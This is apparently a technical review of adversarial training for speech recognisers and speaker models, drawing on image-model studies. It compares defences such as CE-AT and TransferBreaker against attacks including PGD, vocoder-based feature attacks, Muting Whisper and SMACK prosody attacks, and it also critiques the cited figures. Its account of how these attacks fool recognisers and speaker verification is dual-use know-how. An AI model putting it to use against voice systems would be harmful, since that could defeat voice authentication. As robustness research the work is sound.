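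Ten volunteers also compared the adversarial recordings with the originals and could not tell them apart in 86% of pairs. They noticed no significant distortion in 92% of the recordings they heard alone. When they transcribed the adversarial speech, their WER was 5.47%, compared with 75% for the recogniser.

### How much error survives the training

The table shows WERs on English audiobooks. In CE-AT, the first of the four defences, the inner attack raises the recogniser's ordinary cross-entropy loss. MI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM are additive attacks designed to transfer well between models. MI-FGSM adds momentum to the gradient steps, and VMI-FGSM also averages out local variation in the gradient. SlothSpeech, also additive, is designed to slow a recogniser down. Muting Whisper puts a fixed sound, here 0.64 seconds long, before the speech to make Whisper output nothing.

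| Attack | Undefended | CE-AT | Added error that survives CE-AT | Range over all four defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75% | 5.72% | – | – |
| Projected gradient descent (PGD) | 61.06% | 8.69% | 5% | 4–7% |
| MI-FGSM | 77.65% | 16.20% | 14% | 14–15% |
| VMI-FGSM | 78.84% | 30.29% | 33% | 33–45% |
| SlothSpeech | 39.50% | 9.38% | 11% | 9–11% |
| Muting Whisper | 99.52% | 6.11% | under 1% | under 1% |
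| Feature attack | 75.43% | 71.26% | 93% | 87–93% |

The last two columns do not appear in the paper. They come from subtracting each model's WER on clean speech and dividing:

$$\text{surviving share} = \frac{\text{WER}_{\text{defended, attacked}} - \text{WER}_{\text{defended, clean}}}{\text{WER}_{\text{undefended, attacked}} - \text{WER}_{\text{undefended, clean}}}$$

This is $(71.26-5.72)/(75.43-4.75)$, or 93%, for the feature attack and $(8.69-5.72)/(61.06-4.75)$, or 5%, for PGD. CE-AT removed nearly all the extra errors caused by PGD but hardly any of those caused by the feature attack. Even VMI-FGSM, the strongest additive attack on every defended model, lost at least half of its effect.

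The Mandarin results are similar. The feature attack raised the character error rate to 72.3% for the undefended model and 66.6% with CE-AT, and 93% of the added error again remained.

However, parts of the Mandarin table look wrong. With the AudioPure purifier in front of the recogniser, the error rate was 27.7% on clean speech but only 6.0% under Muting Whisper, so the attack appears to have made transcription much better. Also, seven of the nine figures for VMI-FGSM, including all four for adversarial training, equal the corresponding English figure multiplied by 1.0319, to two decimal places. Independent measurements in two languages would almost never differ by the same factor so often, so at least one of the two rows is probably wrong, and the 33% in the table above is less trustworthy than the other shares. The figures for the feature attack show no such pattern, but a replication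 would be especially useful here.

### Attacks made on the undefended copy

Liao and colleagues generated every attack against the undefended model and then tested the defended models on the same recordings. The attacker therefore had white-box access to the target in the "undefended" column, while the attacks in the CE-AT column had to transfer from another model. Part of PGD's fall from 61% to 9% could come simply from the change in weights. Fine-tuning another copy on the same data without adversarial examples would measure that part, but the paper does not report this control.

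Results from Nafez and colleagues give a rough substitute. Their attacks on public models produced an average WER of 136% on those models and 93% on versions with plain fine-tuning. After subtracting the errors on clean speech, about two-thirds of the error added by the attacks remained after plain fine-tuning. Only 5% of the error added by PGD remained after CE-AT, so the adversarial examples used in training probably account for most of CE-AT's protection. An attacker with the defended model's own gradients would still push its WER above 9%.

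This weakness in the test strengthens the result for the feature attack, which kept 93% of its effect without using the defended model. An attacker with white-box access to that model should do at least as well.

But the contrast between 5% and 93% may exaggerate the effect of leaving the training budget, because the feature attack also transfers unusually well to models with no defence. The same recordings gave a WER of 53% on an undefended Whisper-large and about 40% on two recognisers with a different design, wav2vec2 and HuBERT, where most of the other attacks did little. (Whisper-small with CE-AT got more words wrong than undefended Whisper-large did, so a user worried about this attack would have gained more from switching models than from adversarial training.)

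Liao and colleagues name the other three defences as decoding-trajectory, dynamic-margin-weighting and translation-invariant training, but they do not give the perturbation cap, the number of inner attack steps or the number of epochs for any of the four. A model trained only briefly, or against very faint noise, would be easy to defeat. However, all four resisted transferred PGD noise with a cap of 0.02, which is large compared with published work. The four also behave so similarly, with clean WERs within 0.2 points of each other, that they amount to little more than one test of one approach.

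The budgets of the feature attack and PGD can't be shown to be equal. The feature attack was limited to a tenth of the size of the features and PGD to 0.02 per sample, and according to the paper, matching these limits exactly would not be meaningful. The paper compares the attacks by sound quality instead. The feature attack's recordings scored higher than PGD's on all three automatic measures. On one of them, the feature attack scored 3.53, PGD 3.09 and the original recordings 3.71. By these measures, the feature attack did not succeed by making the speech sound worse than PGD did.

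### How close this comes to a change of prosody

In the one example that Liao and colleagues plot, the pitch rises and falls as it did in the original recording, and the spectrograms of the two versions have a correlation of 0.97. The attack also keeps the number of frames the same, so the recording keeps its length and the words stay roughly where they were. Because the attack alters the fine detail of the sounds but largely preserves intonation and timing, a listener who compared the two versions would not say that the speaker had become angry or begun to hurry.

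This attack does resemble one on prosody in one respect, which is that the rebuilt recording is probably far outside any noise budget, although the paper does not report the distance. A vocoder may not reproduce the original waveform's exact alignment, and a delay of one sample can exceed a cap of 0.002. The control recordings went through the same vocoder and are probably about as far from the originals, but they caused few errors, so the harm comes from the particular change that the attacker searched for.

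Muting Whisper shows that an attack can lie outside the training budget and still fail. Its prefix delays all of the speech by 0.64 seconds, which no small perturbation of the samples could do, yet less than 1% of the attack's effect survived adversarial training. The prefix may have depended on details of the original weights, or the trained models may have learned to ignore it.

An attack's success also depends on how many numbers it can adjust. WavLM-Large describes each second of speech with about 50 frames of 1,024 numbers each, so the feature attack can adjust about 51,000 numbers per second. An attack that adds noise can adjust 16,000, and one that changes the pitch and length of each syllable can adjust perhaps ten. The feature attack is therefore closer to a noise attack than to a prosody attack in how precisely it can exploit a model, and its success does not mean that a much more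 restricted attack would work on the same defended models. The result does show that training on additive noise does not make a recogniser robust to every change that listeners barely notice.

### Background voices and phone compression

Adversarial training can also help with changes that were not designed to cause errors. Nafez and colleagues mixed Polish test recordings with babble, the sound of many people talking at once, at a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 15 dB. Separately, they compressed the recordings with AMR-NB, a mobile-phone codec, at 6.7 kilobits per second. The babble has five times the power of the loudest noise they allowed in training, and compression adds no optimised signal. The table compares plain fine-tuning with the full TransferBreaker method.

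| Recogniser and training | Clean speech | Babble | Phone compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-Medium, plain | 9.6% | 12.9% | 17.8% |
| Whisper-Medium, TransferBreaker | 12.0% | 13.2% | 15.6% |
| wav2vec2, plain | 12.2% | 22.6% | 29.1% |
| wav2vec2, TransferBreaker | 16.8% | 20.7% | 25.1% |
| MMS, plain | 8.9% | 15.6% | 20.1% |
| MMS, TransferBreaker | 10.7% | 14.1% | 17.2% |

TransferBreaker had the lower WER in five of the six comparisons, even though its WER on clean speech was higher each time. Compression raised WER by 8 to 17 points after plain fine-tuning and by 4 to 8 points after TransferBreaker. The trade-off might be worthwhile for a company whose customers mostly call from noisy streets.

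It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the adversarial examples. TransferBreaker's penalty term ties each model to the public one, which had learned from much more varied speech than the roughly 30 hours used for fine-tuning. This alone might preserve some tolerance of noise. Nafez and colleagues do not report these tests for standard adversarial training or for a model fine-tuned on recordings with ordinary background noise, a less demanding remedy that most developers would try first.

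### Bird recordings from new places

*Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bioacoustics* (Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger gain for birdsong. The researchers trained models to recognise bird species from recordings that each focused on a particular bird, then tested them on soundscapes recorded in seven places, where many birds may sing at once over wind and insects. Researchers call such a mismatch between training and test data a distribution shift.

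Performance was measured by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model ranks recordings that contain a species above those that do not. Adversarial training raised the average over the seven places from 0.38 to 0.42 for AudioProtoPNet, a model that compares sounds with learned examples, and from 0.38 to 0.41 for a standard convolutional network. These are relative gains of 10.5% and 7.9%, but the abstract gives only the larger one. AudioProtoPNet improved from 0.25 to 0.32 on recordings from the Amazon, which have heavy background noise and overlapping calls, but did not improve on recordings from two of the seven places.

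The gain is more convincing because each result is an average over five training runs. Ordinary training also already included background noise, changes of loudness, mixed recordings and masked frequencies, so the gain came on top of these usual alterations.

But the perturbed inputs may not explain most of the improvement. The adversarial version also perturbed the model's weights during training and penalised differences between its outputs for clean and altered inputs. Heinrich and colleagues tried several input perturbation sizes on a separate validation set. AudioProtoPNet's score rose from 0.49 to 0.56 with a size of 0.001, and to 0.59 with a size of 0.1. About two-thirds of the gain therefore appeared when the inputs barely changed, which suggests that much of it came from perturbing the weights or from the penalty.

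The same models did very badly under attack. Heinrich and colleagues trained them with single-step perturbations of size 0.1, measured on a standardised spectrogram, and attacked them with ten-step PGD. At a size of 0.05, half that used in training, their robustness score was below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. By the score's formula, they had lost more than four-fifths of the accuracy they had on clean recordings. At 0.01, the adversarially trained AudioProtoPNet lost about 65% and the ordinary one about 78%. Adversarial training can therefore improve a model's performance on recordings from unfamiliar forests and still leave it highly vulnerable to attacks within its training budget. One likely reason for this vulnerability is that the attack used in training had only a single step.

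### Why ordinary changes and attacks can give opposite answers

A test on ordinary changes measures an average, and an attack looks for a maximum. Let $T$ be a set of ways to change a recording and $D$ the frequency with which each occurs in normal use. The two quantities are

$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim D}\, \ell\big(f(t(x)), y\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{t \in T}\, \ell\big(f(t(x)), y\big)$$

Training can reduce how often ordinary users meet failures without much reducing an attacker's chance of finding one. Suppose a recogniser fails on 10% of the natural ways to say a sentence, and training reduces this to 1%. Ordinary users would meet a tenth as many failures. But an attacker who wants only a wrong transcript and tries 1,000 random versions, about the number of queries SMACK's searches used, is almost certain to find a failure both before and after training.

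The improvement would matter more if the provider limited the attacker to 50 tries. The chance of at least one failure in those tries is $1-(1-p)^{50}$, where $p$ is the share of versions on which the model fails. This chance is 99.5% for the first model and about 40% for the second.

For noise, the gap between the average and the maximum is enormous. In the linear model from earlier, with 16,000 samples, weights of size $m$ and a cap of 0.002, the worst perturbation shifts the output by $32m$. If each sample instead moves up or down at random, the changes mostly cancel, and the typical shift is

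$$0.002 \times m \times \sqrt{16{,}000} \approx 0.25m$$

Random noise would have to be about 126 times larger in amplitude, or 42 dB louder, to have the same effect. Real recognisers are not linear, but Nafez and colleagues found a similar gap. Whisper-Medium trained with TransferBreaker had a WER of 13.2% in babble at a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 dB, and 57.5% under white-box noise at 27 dB, which has about a sixteenth of the babble's power.

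The gap between the worst case and the typical one may be smaller for prosody. The same linear argument makes the worst case $\sqrt{k}$ times the typical one when there are $k$ equally important controls. If an attacker can set the pitch and length of ten syllables, $k$ is 20 and the ratio is about 4.5. A recogniser's performance on naturally varied speech could then be a better guide to its resistance to prosody attacks than its performance in random noise is to its resistance to PGD. This is only suggestive, because the effects of large changes in pitch and timing are unlikely to add linearly.

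Rankings can also reverse between ordinary distortions and adversarial attacks, as they did for wav2vec2 in Speech Robust Bench. Shah and Raj (2024), in *Revisiting Acoustic Features for Robust ASR*, trained recognisers on different acoustic features, without adversarial training. One of these features, DoGSpec, imitates how a sound can suppress the ear's response to neighbouring frequencies. Under the same benchmark's ordinary distortions, DoGSpec did worse than the usual log-Mel features on two of the three data sets. WER rose by 30.7 points, compared with 28.9 for log-Mel, on English talks, and by 28.4, compared with 25.6, on Spanish audiobooks. Under PGD, DoGSpec had the smallest rise of all the features compared, including log-Mel.

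### The missing test on prosody

Searches of research preprints found no experiment that tested an adversarially trained speech model against an attack that alters prosody, accent, speaking rate or reverberation. One may exist elsewhere, but the closest studies each lack either an adversarially trained speech model or an attack of this kind.

For some speech attributes, the research includes an attack but no adversarially trained model. One example is reverberation, the sound that lingers in a room after its source has stopped. *ClearMask* (2025), a paper on protecting voices from cloning, describes AdvReverb, an attack that fools models by adding reverberation instead of noise. Other examples are SMACK and Jin and colleagues' attack on pitch and rhythm.

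Other evaluations include varied speech, but no attacker controls the variation. Speech Robust Bench, which Shah and Raj used, includes accented speech and different room acoustics, but tests them separately from PGD. The TransferBreaker experiments change pitch and tempo, but not to test prosody. In two of the test attacks, Nafez and colleagues sometimes shifted the pitch or stretched the timing slightly before computing a gradient, so that the resulting noise would transfer better. The recordings given to the defended model were altered only by added noise.

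The nearest experiment with a non-additive attack inside the training loop is in the appendix of *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019), which introduced the attack that removes a recording's weakest components. The appendix describes small models trained to recognise ten keywords. Each learned from recordings without the frequencies weaker than some fraction of the strongest one, from 2% to 32%.

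Training made the models less sensitive to the same attack, but it reduced their accuracy on unaltered speech from 85% to 78.6% at the mildest setting and to 37.8% at the most severe. The test used 20 recordings per keyword, and the paper warns against treating it as strong evidence for the defence. The test also covered only the type of change used in training. When Chen and colleagues used this attack on a speaker model trained on additive noise, the training gave no protection.

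## Evidence from image models

Researchers have tested whether training image models against small pixel changes also protects them from attacks that change something a person could name, such as hair colour or the angle of the picture. The training usually gave little protection, and some of the trained models did worse than ordinary ones. Few such experiments have been done on speech.

### Edited faces

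*SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) trained a face recogniser to tell ten celebrities apart. The adversarial version used seven-step projected gradient descent (PGD), changing each pixel by at most 8 levels on a scale from 0 to 255.

Their own attack uses an image generator that can change one attribute of a face, for instance by adding glasses or turning black hair blonde. Inside the generator, each picture becomes a large array of features. The attacker blends the array for the original picture, $f_{\text{orig}}$, with the array for the edited one, $f_{\text{edit}}$, and the generator's decoder $D$ turns the result back into a picture:

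$$x' = D\big(\beta \odot f_{\text{orig}} + (1-\beta) \odot f_{\text{edit}}\big)$$

Here $\beta$ holds a separate weight between 0 and 1 for every entry in the array, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The attacker adjusts these weights until the recogniser makes a mistake. The table gives accuracies, with a dash where there is no figure.

| Training | Unaltered faces | 20-step PGD | SemanticAdv |
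|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | – | 0% |
| Adversarial, on pixel noise | 86.7% | 46.7% | 10% |

The test was tiny. All the percentages fit a test set of 30 pictures, so the trained model would have got 14 right under PGD and 3 under SemanticAdv. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But the 3-picture difference between the trained model and the ordinary one under SemanticAdv could easily be, and picking one of the ten people at random for each picture would also get about 3 right.

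The attack's strength comes mostly from the fine control that $\beta$ gives, not from the attribute change. Qiu and colleagues also attacked four undefended face verification models, trying to make one person's face pass as a chosen other person's. They succeeded in at most 0.31% of cases when they could adjust only a single number, the strength of the attribute change, and in every case when they could set a separate weight for each entry. SemanticAdv is therefore closer to the feature attack by Liao and colleagues than to a change of pitch or rate.

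Results on faces are more mixed. *StyleAT* (2026) compares defences against two newer face-editing attacks, DiffPrivate and BoundStyle. One defence, DOA, uses adversarial training without semantic changes, and the paper treats it as a close proxy for training on pixel noise. DOA improved accuracy under DiffPrivate by 12.9% at one attack strength, but reduced accuracy under BoundStyle by up to 6%. The paper concludes that robustness to pixel noise does not extend to large, smooth edits.

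### Changes in a latent space

Yüksel, Stich and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization*, altered images in a different way. A normalising flow $F$ is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called a latent code, and can turn the code back into exactly the same image. Changing the code slightly and then decoding it gives a picture that differs from the original in a way that depends on its content:

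$$x' = F^{-1}\big(F(x) + \Delta\big), \qquad \|\Delta\|_2 \leq 1$$

The attack takes three gradient steps to find a $\Delta$ that raises the classifier's loss. Yüksel and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories.

| Training | Unaltered images | Random latent changes | Adversarial latent changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 90.5% | 58.8% |
| PGD on pixels | 86.3% | 76.9% | 36.2% |
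| Random latent changes | 96.3% | 94.1% | 71.2% |
| Adversarial latent changes | 96.6% | 94.6% | 76.4% |

The model trained on pixel noise did worst in every column. Its lower starting accuracy explains only part of this, since it lost more than half of that accuracy under the latent attack, while the ordinary model lost 38%. It was also more sensitive to random, unoptimised latent changes.

These changes far exceeded the pixel budget. On a scale from 0 to 1, the most altered pixel moved by 0.44 on average, compared with 0.03 for PGD. Yüksel and colleagues did not ask people whether the altered pictures still showed the same thing. The latent changes scored much better than PGD noise on an automatic measure of similarity to the training photographs, but a realistic-looking picture can still have drifted towards another category.

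The attacker can also change as many numbers here as with pixel noise, because a flow's code is as long as the image. For a CIFAR-10 picture that is 3,072 numbers, compared with about 20 in the earlier example of a prosody attack.

### Five changes with one setting each

The closest match to a prosody attack is in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022). The attacker can change an image's hue, saturation, brightness and contrast, and rotate it by up to 10 degrees. Each change has one setting for the whole image. The attack runs PGD on these five settings instead of on the pixels, and also searches for the most damaging order to apply the changes in.

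The table shows accuracies for the ResNet-50 network on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. The pixel-noise column gives accuracy under a strong set of four attacks that can change each pixel by at most 8 levels on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet. Composite training combines all five changes with pixel noise.

| Data and training | Unaltered images | Five changes | Pixel noise | Five changes and noise |
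|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.2% | 44.2% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, pixel noise | 87.0% | 21.3% | 49.2% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10, composite | 82.1% | 66.6% | 41.9% | 21.8% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.1% | 20.6% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet, pixel noise | 62.4% | 9.0% | 28.9% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet, composite | 60.0% | 38.9% | 20.9% | 11.8% |

Training on capped pixel noise roughly halved accuracy under the five changes. Hsiung and colleagues tested seven networks trained this way, across three data sets and two designs, and all seven did worse than the ordinary network of the same design. The same is true among only the images that each network classified correctly before the attack.

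Most of these networks came from other researchers, whose training recipes differed in more than the noise, so the size of the harm is uncertain. But seven results in the same direction make it hard to dismiss the harm itself.

The harm varied by type of attack. On CIFAR-10, an attack on brightness alone fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 on 3.3% of the images it had classified correctly and the noise-trained one on 11.7%. For rotation, the figures were 8.0% and 9.3%. The difference may be because noise hides fine detail, so a model trained on it relies more on broad patterns of light and colour, which a change of brightness or hue alters. That would be a case of the conflict that Tramèr and Boneh proved for their artificial task.

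### Some protection against transferred attacks

*Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective* (Zhang, Zhang and Wischik, 2023) reports results that look better for adversarial training. The researchers altered ImageNet photographs with a diffusion model, using an ordinary network to guide the attack, and then tested the altered photographs on other networks. At the strongest attack setting, the photographs fooled an ordinary Inception V3 network 66.9% of the time and an adversarially trained one 51.4%. For EfficientNet B7 networks, the figures were 66.0% and 44.2%. Four older attacks, which tend to change an image's colours noticeably, also worked less often on the adversarially trained version of each network.

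A reduction of a quarter to a third would be useful, but part of it may come from poor transfer, because the attacker never used the trained networks. Hsiung and colleagues optimised the five changes separately for each network they tested, and found that the training did harm. Their result better indicates what to expect from an attacker who can query or copy the target.

Zhang and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network directly, using handwritten digits. PGD succeeded 25.3% of the time and their own attack 100%, but their attack used rejection sampling, which discards failed attempts, so the two figures are not a fair comparison of the attacks.

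### Training on the semantic changes themselves

Composite training made models more robust to the changes it included. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the five changes was 66.6% with composite training and 21.3% with training on noise alone. Composite training lowered accuracy by about 5 points on unaltered images and 7 points under pixel noise. On ImageNet, the drops were 2 and 8 points.

The network trained by Hsiung and colleagues was much less accurate when the attacker combined the five changes with noise, scoring 21.8% on CIFAR-10 and 11.8% on ImageNet. They had to start from a network already trained on noise because training from scratch was unstable. Training the ImageNet version took about three days on 64 graphics cards.

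Adding random changes to the training images gave about two-thirds of the gain from searching for the worst ones. In one comparison, Hsiung and colleagues applied random amounts of the five changes in advance, then continued ordinary adversarial training on noise. On CIFAR-10 with a wider network, accuracy under the five changes was 8.1% after training on noise alone, 47.5% with random changes added and 67.8% with optimised ones. The random changes did not reduce accuracy on unaltered images. This is encouraging for speech, where it is often impossible to compute gradients through the software that makes the changes.

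Yüksel and colleagues found a similar pattern with latent changes. Training on random changes raised accuracy under the latent attack from 58.8% to 71.2%, and training on adversarial changes raised it to 76.4%. Both methods also slightly improved accuracy on unaltered images. But they tested with the same three-step attack used in training, so a longer attack might cause more errors.

*Adversarial Training with Natural Transformation* (Wang, Nepal and colleagues, 2021) used a generator to change lighting, the direction a face is looking and similar attributes, and trained classifiers on the altered images. Accuracy was 0.4 to 2.8 points higher than with ordinary training in seven tasks, including recognising people, cats and cars. The paper reports an improvement of about 8% over adversarial training on pixels in its text, but the largest gain in its tables is 2.3 points. For judging a person's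 age, adding random noise to the latent codes worked better than the paper's method.

These are accuracies on ordinary test images. They are evidence that training on natural changes need not reduce accuracy, but they are not evidence that the classifiers resist an attacker who searches for the worst change.

A defender may need to train on both pixel noise and semantic changes. In *StyleAT*, adding pixel noise to training on semantic changes raised accuracy under strong DiffPrivate attacks by up to 9.3% and made almost no difference under BoundStyle. Zhang and colleagues expect that training on every known attack would eventually reduce accuracy on ordinary images too much. It also would not cover an attack that nobody had thought of. Hsiung and colleagues tested only the changes they had trained on, so it is unclear whether training on hue and rotation would help against other changes,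 such as stretching.

### How far the comparison with speech goes

Adversarial training works in much the same way for images as for speech, and the caps on the perturbation are similar relative to the signal. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses four strong ImageNet classifiers trained with changes to each pixel capped at 4 levels out of 255, or 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. For an image with a root-mean-square (RMS) pixel value of 0.5, noise at that cap has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 30 dB. The ratio was 28 dB in the earlier speech example, which had a cap of 0.002.

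The composite attack also resembles a prosody attack because both have few settings, and each setting changes a large part of the input. Its results are therefore a reason to expect that noise training protects little against changes in pitch or rate, and to check whether such training does harm. They don't show how large either effect would be in speech.

Slowing speech shifts every later sound in time, while changing hue or brightness moves nothing in a picture. Rotation is the nearest image equivalent because it also moves parts of the picture, and noise training did less harm with rotation than with brightness. The harm was largest with brightness, but that result may be the least relevant to speech, because brightness is most like loudness, which many recognisers adjust before processing a recording.

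Training data for speech recognisers also covers more of the relevant variation. Hsiung and colleagues allowed any shift in hue, which can turn a green frog purple, and few training photographs contain purple frogs. Large speech collections, however, contain high and low voices and fast and slow talkers. An ordinary recogniser may therefore tolerate changes of prosody better than an ordinary image classifier tolerates changes of hue. Noise training could leave that tolerance intact, but the image results suggest a real risk of reducing it.

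The comparison is weakest for speaker models. Qiu and colleagues could choose 17 attributes, mostly expressions and hair colours, that leave a person's identity unchanged. But listeners recognise a voice partly by its usual pitch, rhythm and accent. Training a speaker model to ignore these could make it harder to fool with altered prosody, but would also remove information it needs to tell people apart.

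## Training on attribute changes in speech

Yu and colleagues suggest defending against SMACK by putting the attack into the training loop, so that the model practises on altered prosody instead of noise. They say the defender would need access to the model and its data, and would have to design an effective white-box attack, since SMACK uses only the target's output. In the notation for SMACK's generator $G$, the objective would be

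$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \; \max_{p_i \in \mathcal{P}_i} \; L\big(\theta,\, G(w_i, x_i, p_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{P}_i$, which replaces the noise budget, is the set of prosody vectors that the inner attack may use for recording $i$. Searches of research preprints found no speech model trained this way, so the benefits and drawbacks below are mostly estimates.

### Why SMACK's own search is too slow

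SMACK's search has two stages. A genetic algorithm first keeps a population of prosody vectors, combines and mutates the best ones, and sometimes inserts or deletes numbers, because the best length for a vector depends on the sentence. The search then refines the best vector by estimating a gradient. It adds random changes $u_k$ of size $\sigma$ to the vector and weights each change by the loss that results:

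$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{\sigma K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} L\big(G(w, x, p+\sigma u_k)\big)\, u_k$$

Each of the $K$ terms requires a new recording and a new query, and the result is only an estimate of the gradient. A defender who can compute gradients through the model and the generator gets the exact gradient from one forward and one backward pass.

The search also solves a harder problem than adversarial training requires. It pushes the transcript towards one chosen sentence, measuring progress from the transcript alone. The inner attack in adversarial training only has to raise the loss on the correct transcript, which the defender can compute directly.

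SMACK took an average of 474 seconds per example against speech recognisers (1,157 queries at 0.41 seconds each) and 525 seconds against speaker systems. The gradient-based feature attack by Liao and colleagues took about 10 seconds for 50 steps. The table converts these times into how long the work would take on one graphics card. LibriSpeech, the audiobook collection, has roughly 280,000 training recordings.

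| Inner attack | One example | 2,000 examples | One pass over LibriSpeech |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMACK | 474 seconds | 11 days | 1,540 days |
| Feature attack, 50 steps | 10 seconds | 5.6 hours | 32 days |
| Feature attack, 10 steps | 2 seconds | 1.1 hours | 6.5 days |

The last row assumes that time is proportional to the number of steps. On 64 cards, the number Hsiung and colleagues used for their largest image model, one pass would take 24 days with SMACK and half a day with the 50-step attack. The developer would have to repeat the pass in every epoch.

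The comparison is rough. Yu and colleagues used an RTX 3080, a consumer card, while Liao and colleagues used an L20, a data-centre card. An untargeted version of SMACK would probably need fewer queries, but SMACK's original sentences had at most 36 characters, so it might take longer on LibriSpeech recordings, which last about 12 seconds on average. The feature attack's 10 seconds indicate how fast a gradient attack through a vocoder can be, but that attack leaves prosody largely unchanged, and a prosody attack might need more steps.

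Fine-tuning would take much less computation. Thirty hours of speech would make 21,600 five-second recordings, and a ten-step attack on them at the same speed would take 12 hours per epoch. Nafez and colleagues used about that much speech for standard adversarial training of Whisper-Medium, which took 2.9 hours per epoch.

### Getting gradients to the prosody controls

SMACK's generator is a chain of neural networks that ends in a vocoder, so a defender should be able to pass the gradient back to the prosody vector, much as Liao and colleagues pass gradients through their frozen vocoder. The vector's length has no gradient because it changes in whole steps, but a defender could fix the length for each sentence or try a few lengths.

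Interpretable controls, such as pitch in semitones, would make the attack easier to limit, but ordinary audio software often blocks gradients. *Pitch Imperfect* (2025) describes a prosody-based detector of fake speech that measures pitch with a non-differentiable path-finding algorithm. The paper counts this as protection against simple attacks, but it would equally hinder a defender who wanted to train the detector adversarially. A generator that takes a pitch curve as input avoids the problem because the defender can measure the original pitch once, before the attack begins.

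The training data should also include generated recordings with unchanged prosody. Otherwise, the model might perform better under attack only because it has adapted to the generator's sound.

### Setting a limit that listeners accept

SMACK penalizes unnatural speech instead of setting a fixed limit on prosody. The penalty comes from NISQA, a neural network that rates speech quality from 1 to 5. The ratings varied with the target phrase, averaging 3.70 for "turn off the light" and 2.95 for "make a credit card payment".

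*Attacking UTMOS* (2026) notes that attacks that penalized the perturbation's size succeeded more often, and with less distortion, than earlier attacks with a hard limit. But a hard limit makes it clearer which changes the model has trained on. Hsiung and colleagues gave each image change its own interval, and a speech developer could do the same, for instance by allowing each syllable to last between 0.8 and 1.25 times its original length.

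Using an automatic quality score instead of such intervals is risky. If the inner attack has gradients through the scorer, it can find speech that raises the score without sounding any better. Liao and colleagues used three scorers to choose their attack settings, including UTMOS, which *Attacking UTMOS* examines, but they also tested the result on listeners.

Limiting changes to the generator's latent code is no safer. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) describes AudioShield, an attack that changes a recording's latent code and decodes it back into speech, and argues that the decoder is smooth enough for a small change in the code to leave the audio similar. But *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, which proposes a rival attack, reports that the words in AudioShield's recordings were difficult to hear clearly and that the signal-to-noise ratio was about -2.4 dB. The ratio alone is weak evidence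 of a problem, since raising a tone by less than a semitone gives about -3 dB. The unclear words matter more, because a recogniser should not have to transcribe words that people cannot hear.

Listeners therefore have to set the intervals. They should hear the versions that the inner attack picks as well as random ones, because the attack will select for any flaws the intervals allow.

### When the correct answer changes

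Adversarial training assumes that the altered recording still has its original label. Faint noise rarely breaks this assumption, but changes to prosody can break it by changing which word is spoken. In Mandarin, the syllable "mai" means "buy" with a dipping tone and "sell" with a falling one. Raising the pitch of the whole sentence keeps the shape of each tone, but an attack that sets the pitch of each syllable separately can turn one word into the other. Changing the length of a vowel can do the same in Finnish, where "tuli" means "fire" and "tuuli" means "wind". If the developer keeps the original transcript, the model learns to transcribe a clearly spoken word as a different one.

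Searching for a high loss makes false labels more common. Suppose 1% of the permitted versions of a sentence contain a different word. Random alterations would then give 1% of the training examples a false label. If an inner attack tries 20 random versions and keeps the one with the highest loss, at least one of the 20 will be falsely labelled 18% of the time. A good recogniser will usually give that version the highest loss, because it correctly transcribes the new word. As the recogniser becomes more accurate, false labels account for a larger share of its remaining apparent errors.

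Training speaker models on prosody changes is difficult because prosody is part of the evidence for who is speaking. For this reason, SMACK's generator keeps one summary of prosody fixed and changes only the moment-to-moment details.

The problem is smaller if the developer alters only the recordings of impostors. If a stranger changes their rhythm and pitch to pass as an enrolled customer, the model should reject them even if they no longer sound like themselves, provided that they do not sound like the customer. The developer can therefore train the model to reject altered impostors without also training it to accept the customer under every kind of prosody. This would not help against someone who alters their voice to avoid recognition.

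Attribute changes are harder still to use when training emotion recognisers. *Best Practices for Noise-Based Augmentation* (2021) found that changing speed or pitch changes which emotion people perceive, and concluded that such changes are unsuitable for this training. For example, if an angry sentence is sped up, its transcript and speaker labels may still be correct while its emotion label is wrong.

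### Random changes of pitch and speed

Many developers already vary pitch and speed at random. *The NPU-MSXF Speech-to-Speech Translation System for IWSLT 2023 Speech-to-Speech Translation Task* (2023) describes a recogniser trained on speech at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 times its original speed, with small shifts of pitch. Speeding up a recording by resampling also raises its pitch, according to *Data Augmentation For Children's Speech Recognition* (2020). A 10% increase in speed raises the pitch by about 1.7 semitones.

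That paper also raised the pitch of adult speech to make it resemble children's, and got the best results with a rise of 2.5 to 3.7 semitones, or 16% to 24%. This is reasonable for training a speech recogniser because the transcripts stay correct, but a speaker model trained to treat the adult voice and the childlike one as the same person would learn something false.

Training with random changes can also alter the features instead of the sound. *SpecAugment* (Park, Chan and colleagues, 2019) stretched parts of the spectrogram in time and hid random blocks of time and frequency. Its recogniser had a word error rate (WER) of 6.8% on LibriSpeech's harder test set without a separate language model, better than any earlier system.

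None of these methods searches for the most damaging changes. They also usually apply one speed or pitch setting to the whole sentence, so the model may never be trained on speech with one syllable stretched and the next shortened, a change SMACK can make.

*SapAugment* (2020) learns a policy that decides how to alter each recording based on how difficult it currently is for the model, as measured by the loss. A simpler method would be to make ten random versions of each recording and train on the one with the highest loss. This needs no gradients through the audio software. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, training would take a little over four times as long as usual, plus the time to alter the audio.

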